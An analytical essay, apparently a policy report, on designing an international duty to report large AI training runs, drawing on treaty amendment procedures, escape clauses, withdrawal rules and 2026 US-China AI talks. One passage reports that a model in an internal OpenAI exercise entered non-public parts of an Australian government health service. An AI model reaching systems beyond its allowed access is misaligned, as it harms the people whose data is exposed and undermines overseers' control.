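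The London treaty set new limits, and states designed ships to avoid them. It put tighter limits on cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, so Japan and the United States built large cruisers with fifteen smaller guns each. Japan later refitted its four with 8-inch guns. The treaty also left most ships under 600 tons unrestricted, so Japan designed torpedo boats below that limit and loaded them with so many weapons that one capsized in 1934.

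The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical change, but the cruiser competition started much sooner. Still, the treaty halted the race in battleships, the most expensive ships of the time, for more than a decade. Redirecting a competition can be worthwhile if the new one is cheaper or less dangerous.

A cap on training compute would probably have similar effects because, as Finke notes, it leaves developers free to improve their data and algorithms. A reporting threshold gives developers much less reason to change their plans, since they can still train a model above it if they file a report. But a developer that values secrecy might well stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to stay below a threshold of 10²⁶, and the longer the threshold stays fixed, the better developers will get at planning around it.

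### How existing regimes change their own rules

The Montreal Protocol has one of the strongest procedures for change. Its parties can adjust the timetable for cutting any chemical the treaty already controls. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, according to the article quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A party that objects can avoid the change only by leaving the treaty.

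Parties have used this power repeatedly. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from the second meeting of the parties and from meetings in 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others. Adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). But the power covers only chemicals already on the controlled list. Adding a new group requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016 the parties agreed on an amendment to cut a group of refrigerants called HFCs, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

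Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent. Older treaties required a set share of the parties, such as two-thirds, to accept an amendment before it took effect, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) blames this requirement for long delays. Abashidze's *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* describes tacit acceptance as a response to the changing needs of maritime governance. Under SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea, most technical amendments count as accepted after two years unless more than a third of governments object, according to Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force*. Governments with half of the world's merchant shipping can also block an amendment, and a single government that objects can stay outside it. The committee that adopts an amendment may shorten the two years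 to one. The legal database i-law lists amendments from June 2017 and May 2018 that both took effect on 1 January 2020.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quick route for technical changes to its lists of chemicals, but a single objection can block it. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed that October to add two families of such agents. The OPCW's executive council endorsed the proposal in January 2019, and it would have been approved if no party had objected within 90 days. An objection sent it to the annual conference, which approved it in November together with a revised Russian proposal. The changes took effect in June 2020 and were the first to the lists since the convention came into force in 1997.

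The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold by itself, and must do so when changes such as better algorithms make it necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to block the change and can extend this to six. To object, Parliament needs a majority of its members and the Council needs a qualified majority.

The last column below shows how much the compute needed for a given capability would fall during each procedure, assuming it falls threefold a year.

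| Procedure | Vote | Right to object | Time taken | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups | None, short of leaving | About 14 months (1995 case, with six months' notice of the proposal) | 3.6-fold |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of governments voting in committee | A third can block; one objector can stay outside | 19 and 30 months after adoption (2018 and 2017 cases) | 6-fold and 16-fold |
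| Chemical weapons lists | Council recommends, then silence or a conference decision | One objection sends the change to the conference | 20 months (2018–2020 case) | 6-fold |
| AI Act threshold | Commission alone | Parliament or Council can block | 3–6 months after adoption | 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold |

The quickest procedure belongs to a union whose members already share a parliament and a court. Rival powers are unlikely to give a common body as much freedom. The other three procedures each took more than a year. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would fall about 46-fold in the 20 months it took to change the chemical lists, and the new threshold would already be out of date when introduced.

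### Can a fixed procedure stand in for a fixed number?

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that rules can change and still be predictable enough for states to join. Its parties accepted that a majority could tighten their obligations, yet every state has joined and stayed. However, they knew which chemicals the majority could restrict further and could guess that the timetables would get stricter. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, so the protocol does not show what a large power would do after losing an important vote.

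An AI agreement could limit its procedure in a similar way. Suppose that it starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the parties may change the threshold by at most a factor of three each year, but never set it below 10²⁵ or above 10²⁷. A government can then work out the whole range before it joins:

- after one year, between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶
- after two years, between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁶
- from the third year, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷

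At worst, a state will have to report every run that costs more than about $10 million at MIRI's price. That is less certain than a single number, but the state's officials can judge whether they could accept it.

The limits also make it harder for the threshold to keep up with the technology. If methods improved tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 10²³ FLOP within three years to cover the same capability, and the floor of 10²⁵ would be a hundred times too high. Negotiators can use the limits to strike a balance between predictability and keeping up with the technology, but they can't remove the conflict between the two.

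Changing what states must report should be harder than changing the threshold for reporting. A lower threshold brings in more reports of a kind that governments have already accepted, whereas a new question may expose a new kind of secret. The Montreal Protocol's division between adjustments and amendments would work well here. Parties could change the threshold by vote, but each state would have to ratify a demand for training code or access to a data centre.

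Voting rights would be harder to agree on. A hundred members without frontier developers could outvote the United States and China, which host most of those developers, so both countries would probably insist on a veto. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes further by starting with an executive council of only those two, partly because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent. Other members would lose most of their control over the treaty in exchange for making it easier to adapt.

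SOLAS instead lets states that object to a change stay outside it. In an AI agreement, this could leave China reporting runs above 10²⁶ FLOP while the United States reported those above 3.3 × 10²⁵. The United States would soon complain that it was giving more information than it received, unless each state had to report to another only as much as the other had to report to it.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the two powers disagree. If the threshold stays at 10²⁶ until both approve a change, whichever power prefers fewer reports can block every update. If the threshold falls on a set schedule until both agree to stop it, that power has to persuade the other to stop. The second rule works better when diplomacy is slow, because updates don't require a meeting, and states can still see the whole schedule before they join. But it is more likely to flood the secretariat with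 trivial reports if progress is slower than the schedule assumes.

### Stepping out without leaving

A state may be content with the rules in general but find them intolerable for a few months. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. In the paper's model, two governments first negotiate the penalty for using the clause, then set their trade barriers over a series of periods. In each period, political pressure at home may rise or fall unexpectedly. A government that gives in to the pressure accepts the penalty and then returns to cooperation.

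The amount a government gives up to use the clause has to lie between two limits. Suppose membership of a reporting agreement is worth 9 to a government, the value of other states' reports in an earlier example. Withholding a report would be worth 1 to it in 80% of quarters, 4 in 15%, and 20 in the remaining 5%, during a crisis. If it withholds a report without using the clause, it loses its membership.

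| Price of using the clause | How often the state withholds a report | What happens to the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every quarter | It survives in name only |
| 3 | One quarter in five | It survives |
| 6 | One quarter in twenty | It survives |
| 12 | Only in a crisis, by breaking the agreement | It has a 36% chance of lasting five years |

Trade practice partly fits the model. Countries that used GATT's main escape clause had to compensate the exporters they harmed or face retaliation, and they used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the anti-dumping clause, which targets exports sold at unfairly low prices and was easier to use, more than 2,000 times between 1970 and the mid-1990s. The negotiators who created the WTO then made the main clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of each use.

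Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reviews later evidence that fits the model less well. Compensation and retaliation had become minor under GATT. Governments instead had to show that their circumstances met set criteria, and others could challenge them before the WTO, as happened when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. In human rights treaties, stable democracies with strong courts are the most likely to use escape clauses openly, and one study found that they did not commit more violations when they did so. Autocracies did commit more violations during declared emergencies. An escape clause that relied on voters and judges to prevent abuse would therefore work least well where governments are least accountable.

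Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties often have no escape clauses. They suggest that domestic pressure is more predictable there, since armed forces help to shape the agreements and the public is less involved. Frontier AI looks more like trade, because private companies would have to do the reporting and would lobby against it. But a pause in reporting is more dangerous than a temporary tariff, because importers notice a tariff at once, while a developer could complete a whole unreported training run during a three-month pause.

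An escape clause for reporting could therefore postpone disclosure instead of cancelling it. A state that invoked it would openly declare that it was withholding a report, send the report's cryptographic fingerprint immediately and release the contents within a year. As a penalty, it would not receive the other parties' detailed reports until it did. The other parties would still know that a large run existed, even if they knew nothing else about it.

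Such a clause might also make the first agreement easier to reach. In Fearon's model, states bargain harder when they expect a deal to last. Rosendorff and Milner reply that a state has less reason to hold out for perfect terms if it can later set aside any that hurt it. The clause would help most with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to include military models.

### Agreements with an end date

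An end date gives every party the same chance to reconsider. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that do not know how an agreement will divide its benefits but learn from experience. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they gain from a limited term followed by renegotiation. Random events reduce the gain because they make it harder to tell which effects come from the agreement.

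Suppose a government thinks a ten-year reporting agreement is equally likely to be worth +3 or −4 to it each year. If it can't leave early, it expects to lose 5 overall, so it refuses to join. If it can reconsider after two years and let a bad agreement lapse, it expects to gain 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 8 = 11. Even if the review itself reduces this by 3, joining is worth 8. But if other events make the agreement's effects so hard to assess that the government misjudges it 30% of the time, the expected value before that reduction falls to 2.6. Subtracting 3 for the review makes it negative, so the government stays out.

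Koremenos applies the model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons could not tell how the treaty would affect their civilian nuclear industries. They accepted a first term of 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) then tested a related model on a random sample of agreements from four fields. As the model predicted, states used limited terms more often when they were more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less often when such terms were burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the institutions already surrounding a negotiation also affect how long states commit themselves, so uncertainty is probably not the only influence.

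Evidence from investment treaties also suggests that states learn. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) argues that governments renegotiate these treaties when they learn more about the treaties' legal and political consequences.

After a year, the secretariat of an AI reporting agreement could count the reports and see how many concerned models far behind the frontier. It would take longer to tell whether the reports had calmed a race, because elections, chip sales and new models would affect the race at the same time. So it would make sense to review the threshold every year but wait about five years before deciding the future of the whole agreement.

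Rosendorff and Milner expect renegotiating a whole agreement to be more burdensome and succeed less often than using an escape clause. If they are right, states should not rely on the five-year decision to correct a bad threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 243-fold before that decision.

### Which conditions for relaxing a limit apply to a duty to report?

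Finke examines how states might loosen a cap on training compute, and judges seven types of condition for doing so by four criteria. These are accuracy (how well the condition tracks whether AI development has become safe), verifiability (how clearly the parties can tell that they have met it), how much sovereignty it leaves to states, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. The grades below are Finke's, and the last column shows how the conditions would apply to an agreement without a cap.

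| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Use for a duty that only reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit stays | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Possible, if states can withdraw |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | Good |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | Good |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Poor |
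| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | Poor |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Poor |
| Conditions left to a later decision | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | Good |

Preparedness covers research on AI safety and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. A council of experts might judge it, or developers might have to show that testers could not get a capable model to produce harmful output. Such evidence matters greatly in deciding when to lift a cap, because lifting it too early could cause a catastrophe, while waiting too long would deprive people of useful models. A reporting duty does not stop anyone from training a model, so states don't have to prove that AI is safe before relaxing the duty.

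A period without incidents is also a poor reason to stop reporting. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep a cap could stage incidents, and that calm under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without one. A serious incident might justify adding questions to the reporting form, but a year without one would not make states less interested in foreign training runs. A single global project would reduce rivals' need to report to one another, though states would still want to hear about large runs outside it.

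Finke ranks accuracy first for a cap, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy matters less for a reporting duty, because keeping one too long mostly means extra paperwork and some exposed secrets. This favours simple conditions such as a fixed term, whose main weakness in Finke's grading is low accuracy.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose parties committed to research on the ozone layer before they agreed on the limits in the Montreal Protocol. States could similarly begin reporting with a simple threshold and a short form, and leave the formula for later years to a body that had seen the first reports.

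Finke points out that when a cap has an end date, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can prepare large runs for the day after. A reporting agreement gives them less reason to wait, since they can train whenever they like, but a company with an important secret might still delay a run by a few weeks to avoid disclosing it.

### How easily should a state be able to leave?

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can leave only in narrow circumstances. It can leave if all the parties agree, or if it can show that they meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but normally only one that the parties did not foresee. A government would have trouble using this argument about AI, because everyone who signs an AI treaty expects the technology to change.

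Most drafters therefore include an exit clause. Helfer cites a study by Koremenos and Nau in which 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties had one, although fewer than half of the security agreements did. States rarely use these clauses. The 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties in Helfer's data. An easy exit encourages states to join and to accept deeper commitments. But it also lets them threaten to leave whenever they want a concession, and it gives other members less reason to invest in complying.

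The most common notice periods are six and twelve months. Finke recommends four months for a cap on training, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about four months, and the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt site is twelve months.

A reporting agreement can ask for longer notice of withdrawal, because a state waiting to leave can go on training and gives up only its secrecy. Suppose a state must report each large run 30 days before it starts, and gives twelve months' notice on 1 January 2028. The other states would hear of every large run it planned to start before the end of January 2029. With four months' notice, they would hear only of runs planned to start before about the beginning of June 2028, which would give most of them too little time to build a new data centre in response.

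A long notice period works only if the departing state observes it. Russia stopped sending its New START notifications without withdrawing from the treaty. Many arms treaties require a departing state to name the extraordinary events that made it leave, but generally let it judge those reasons itself. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it cited the threat of attack by terrorists and hostile states, and Russia could not prevent its departure.

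Withdrawal can also be a way of updating the rules. In some shipping and labour treaties, a state that ratifies a new version automatically leaves the old one. An AI agreement could use the same method to replace its reporting form without a gap in reporting. Its drafters would have to specify what two states owe each other while one uses the old form and the other uses the new one. Otherwise, the change could leave the two most important members without a common duty to report.

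## Which states would join now, and what holds the others back?

States that train no frontier models would probably join a reporting agreement first, because they have little to disclose. Their membership alone would achieve little, since most frontier runs take place in the United States and China. Neither government has offered to report training runs. In 2026 they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, which is a smaller promise, and by early December they had not said publicly what counts as an incident.

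### What the leading state would reveal and learn

The United States has the strongest developers, so it would have the most sensitive information to disclose. Its notices would show how many large runs were under way and roughly when they would end, which would help a rival guess when the next generation of models would arrive.

In return, the United States would learn whether its lead was shrinking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value talks with China for a similar reason, because they think the talks could show Washington how far Beijing has advanced and where it is vulnerable. Regular notices would cover less than talks between officials, but if both sides kept their word, the notices would keep arriving when relations were bad.

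Washington's aims with China are less clear. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In November he said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Keeping models away from non-state actors requires China's help, but trying to stay ahead gives Washington a reason to tell China as little as possible.

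Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. If he is right, reports showing that China had nearly caught up could weaken American support for the agreement that produced them.

### When would a state that is ahead hold back?

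*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that could each build superintelligence. The model covers a moratorium, which requires far more of states than reporting does, but it helps explain which state would be harder to bring into any agreement.

Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it causes no disaster if it eventually wins. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A safe win is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing if W is 1. A disaster is a loss of C for both states, and C can be greater than 1. The other two variables are the leader's head start and how uncertain the states are about what superintelligence requires.

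Here is a simplified version of the argument, with invented chances of winning. In a close race, the leader wins 60% of the time if both states make the same choice, 75% if only the leader races, and 45% if only the follower does. In a lopsided race, the leader wins 90%, 95% and 80% of the time in the same three cases.

In the lopsided race when W is 1, the follower wins 10% of the time if both states pause, which is worth 0.1. If it races while the leader pauses, it wins 20% of the time and its expected payoff is 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is at least as good when C is at least 2.3, which means that a disaster must be more than twice as bad as a safe win is good. The table gives the same calculation for each case, assuming that the other state pauses.

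| Race | Winner's advantage (W) | Leader pauses if C is at least | Follower pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Close | 0.7 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Lopsided | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Lopsided | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 |

The follower is harder to persuade than the leader in every row. A leader with a large head start pauses even if a disaster would be no worse for it than losing the race, because racing would risk a prize it will probably win anyway. The follower has little chance of winning by being careful, so racing recklessly may look like its best option.

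Roussel and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. If both states fear disaster enough, both pause. If they are close together and fear each other more than disaster, both race. If the gap between them is wide and the follower is not very afraid of disaster, the leader pauses and the follower races. The fourth outcome, which they call Trust, is the trust dilemma described earlier, where reports would help most.

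A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, as the table shows. Some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% risk comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely. The result also depends on how bad governments think a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, and cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Leaders may see things differently from the public. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen in November that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements.

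States could reduce the winner's advantage by promising in advance to share the benefits of winning, but a state that won a decisive advantage could break its promise. Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a possible remedy in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A security processor attached to each AI chip would prove what the chip had done and restrict what it could do later. States could use these processors to guarantee a balance of power or to protect each other's sovereignty.

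An agreement would appeal to a leading state if it gave some assurance that a rival could not use a pause to overtake it. A state that is behind would want to know that the leader could not later shut it out. Aarne and Petrie's formal analysis suggests that agreements of this kind could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though it gives each state only two choices and considers only two possible outcomes.

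A follower would also need to trust hardware that the leader may have designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs could supply its own security processor for every chip, with the device locking if the two processors disagreed, or that each bloc could build the protective casing around the other's chips. Duplication might raise the added cost from, say, 5% to 10%, which they think states could accept. The casing is the hardest part, because physical defences are less well understood than software. The secure hardware still needs years of development, so states deciding now whether to join an agreement could not rely on it.

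### What the close follower fears

China would learn more about the size and timing of American runs than it can from press releases. But its own reports could reveal how well American chip controls are working, and Washington might then tighten them.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If China reported that one of its developers was training a model on American chips rented in a third country, the developer could lose access to those chips before the run ended.

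A short reporting form would reduce this danger. Under the specimen report described earlier, the home government keeps the cluster's address and owner to itself, and other parties learn only the approximate dates and size of the run. They could still use these to estimate how many chips it needed. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days at 40% utilisation, for example, would need nearly 290,000 H100-class chips. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips. If a Chinese report suggested otherwise, the US government might look for the source of the chips and try to cut it off.

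Access to better chips would probably be the most persuasive thing the United States could offer China in return for joining, but it is also what the United States seems least willing to give. Trump told Fox News that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics. On 20 November he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. Selling chips would also help China train larger models, so the United States would give up part of its lead to get China to join. The offer will be worth less as China builds more of its own chips.

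A smaller concession would be to promise not to use reports to enforce export controls. The agreement could forbid governments from passing the reports to the officials who grant export licences. China could not easily check that the United States was complying, but a new restriction on a chip supplier shortly after a report would look suspicious.

Xi has repeatedly supported cooperation on AI. In Shenzhen he called for China and the United States to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His support makes it harder for China to reject reporting on principle. But governments can support coordination in general without disclosing anything, and China has not publicly proposed a duty to report training runs.

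### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no large runs to report. Their reports would matter mainly if they hosted data centres that foreign developers used, as Malaysia or a Gulf state might. Such a country could provide a second account of a run that the developer's government had also reported.

Models trained elsewhere can harm these countries. During an internal OpenAI exercise in June 2026, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing, so it would have no right to a warning through it. Under a wider agreement, such countries would at least learn that a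 powerful model was coming.

The European Union has few frontier developers, but it could still contribute information about large training runs, because developers that sell there already have to notify the Commission of them. It could join without writing much new law, but other members would have to protect the companies' secrets before it could share the notices.

Access to advanced chips is the obvious reward for joining. According to HeadTopics, the November rule requires licences to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Washington could offer easier licences to countries that reported every large training run on their territory, which would be valuable to governments trying to attract data centres. But American policy is becoming more restrictive. KJZZ reports that on 20 November Trump said he would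 not let American companies build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried.

Access to models might be easier to grant, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw access later. Members' safety institutes could test a model before release, or use it to find weaknesses in their own public systems. Access would be most valuable for models that nobody can download, although the advantage might last only months before similar models became freely available.

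Benefits such as medical discoveries would give states a reason to join only if they were reserved for members. If the leading states shared a new drug with everyone, a country would gain nothing extra by joining. But withholding the drug from outsiders would leave patients in those countries without it. Technical training and computing time are easier to reserve for members.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose penalising states that stay out. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each state's laws and regulators met them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose production used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions AI chips. International aviation works similarly. An international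 body audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from countries with poor oversight.

Certification would suit a reporting duty better than many of the other tasks it might have to cover. To be certified, a state would need a law requiring notices, an office to receive them and a record of passing them on. A country without frontier developers could meet that standard with a few officials, so avoiding even a modest loss of trade should make joining worthwhile.

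The ban on imports would be hard to enforce because customs officers cannot tell whether a foreign AI model helped design a car part or write the software in a washing machine. Restrictions on chip sales would be more practical because officers can count the chips in a crate.

Neither measure would get the United States or China to join. Most countries could not stop trading with either one over a missing certificate, and a chip ban would have little effect without American support. The plan could bring in countries like Brazil once the United States had joined. Barrett's work on environmental treaties similarly suggests that trade restrictions become effective only after enough important countries are members.

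### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. According to TAG24, the two countries had achieved little further cooperation since 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

The idea of a warning channel took shape over the weekend of 19–20 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on it in his meetings with Chinese officials before the next summit. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

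On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warnings about incidents. China described the results in similar terms. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China still used "AI" in its statement. The two sides planned another exchange by November.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the US and Chinese governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He confirmed that each government would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

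Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

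The next day, however, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ. He may accept a deal with China alone even if he rejects rules made by an international body. A bilateral exchange of reports would then be possible, though he has not committed to one.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI exchange planned for November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date. Accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe the presidents discussing AI but no working session of the dialogue. The leaders' meeting may have replaced the exchange.

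Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit, which *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (WLRN, 2026) places at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The United States had cut back the summit's wider agenda, and *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that people familiar with the plans saw it mainly as a setting for the two presidents. Neither government had announced a plan to discuss reports on training runs there.

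The dialogue's link to trade talks could also be a weakness. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, the same officials would be discussing AI and fighting over tariffs.

### Turning an incident channel into a duty to report

An incident channel is not a duty to report training runs, and the two would work quite differently.

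| | Incident channel agreed in 2026 | Duty to report training runs |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a message | A serious incident, not yet publicly defined | A planned run above a fixed size |
| When it is sent | After something has gone wrong | Before training starts |
| How often | Perhaps never | For every large run |
| Who decides that a message is due | Apparently the government where the incident happened | The agreed threshold |

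The smallest change would be a sentence requiring the United States and China to notify each other 30 days before any training run on their territory that is expected to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Each country would also need a domestic law requiring its developers to supply the figures. The United States has no such law, and none is publicly known in China.

The incident channel needs some of the same groundwork. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He expects the channel to need its own technical staff. Once in place, that staff could also handle notices of training runs at little extra cost.

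Bessent's interest in testing before release could also lead to a reporting agreement. Two governments that compare their testing methods could agree to tell each other when a model enters its final round of tests, and later to give that notice earlier, at the start of training. Each step would disclose only a little more, so either government could stop if the other did not reciprocate.

The United States and the Soviet Union took 25 years to move from emergency messages to routine notices of missile launches. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents and of planned missile launches in the other's direction, and in 1988 they reached a broader agreement on launch notices. AI could change a great deal in far less time, and training runs are harder to observe than missile launches.

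A channel could cause trouble without a clear definition of which incidents need a warning. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for deciding this, according to EconoTimes. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company and no warning came, Beijing might take the silence to mean the attack was deliberate.

### What states accepted in the Council of Europe's treaty

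The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, along with several smaller European countries. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed.

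The convention requires governments to ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, tell people where the context calls for it that they are dealing with an AI system, and offer remedies for serious harm. Each government may apply the convention's rules to private companies or address the risks from them in other ways.

The convention requires each party to tell the others, within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, what it has done to apply the convention. Parties do not have to describe what their companies are training. The convention also largely excludes national defence and research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. These exceptions exclude most of what a reporting agreement would cover.

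The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. A year after it opened for signature, it still had too few. The convention only partly fits the pattern of shallow treaties described earlier. It demanded little enough that the United States, the leading AI power, signed it, but parliaments can take years to ratify even a modest treaty. The Biden administration signed for the United States, so the signature is weak evidence of whether Trump would accept a new treaty.

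### How much further could the two powers go?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have produced nearly as much as US-China relations currently allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. As a result, neither wants to give up a chance of winning. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

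His objection applies most strongly to a limit on training, which would freeze the American lead or give China time to close it. A duty to report would leave both countries free to compete. But a report can show how narrow the gap is, which the leader may not want to confirm. Reporting only broad ranges for the size of training runs would partly address this concern.

Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. According to EconoTimes, he expects cooperation to begin with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust could hinder even those. Notice of a training run might qualify if it gave only a size range and approximate dates, but disclosing the exact size or allowing a visit to a data centre would not.

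Triolo thinks that an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that its survival would depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information. A channel for routine reports would be harder to sustain, because it would carry far more commercial information and one leak could persuade companies to resist every later request. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has the more modest near-term goal of getting each government to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI. Without that conversation, the two sides would struggle to agree on which runs should be reported.

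McGuire's and Chan's judgements are about present politics, which can change. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Trump's rhetoric has moved from rejecting guardrails to promising joint ones. A serious accident could make both governments more willing to share information, or lead each to blame the other.

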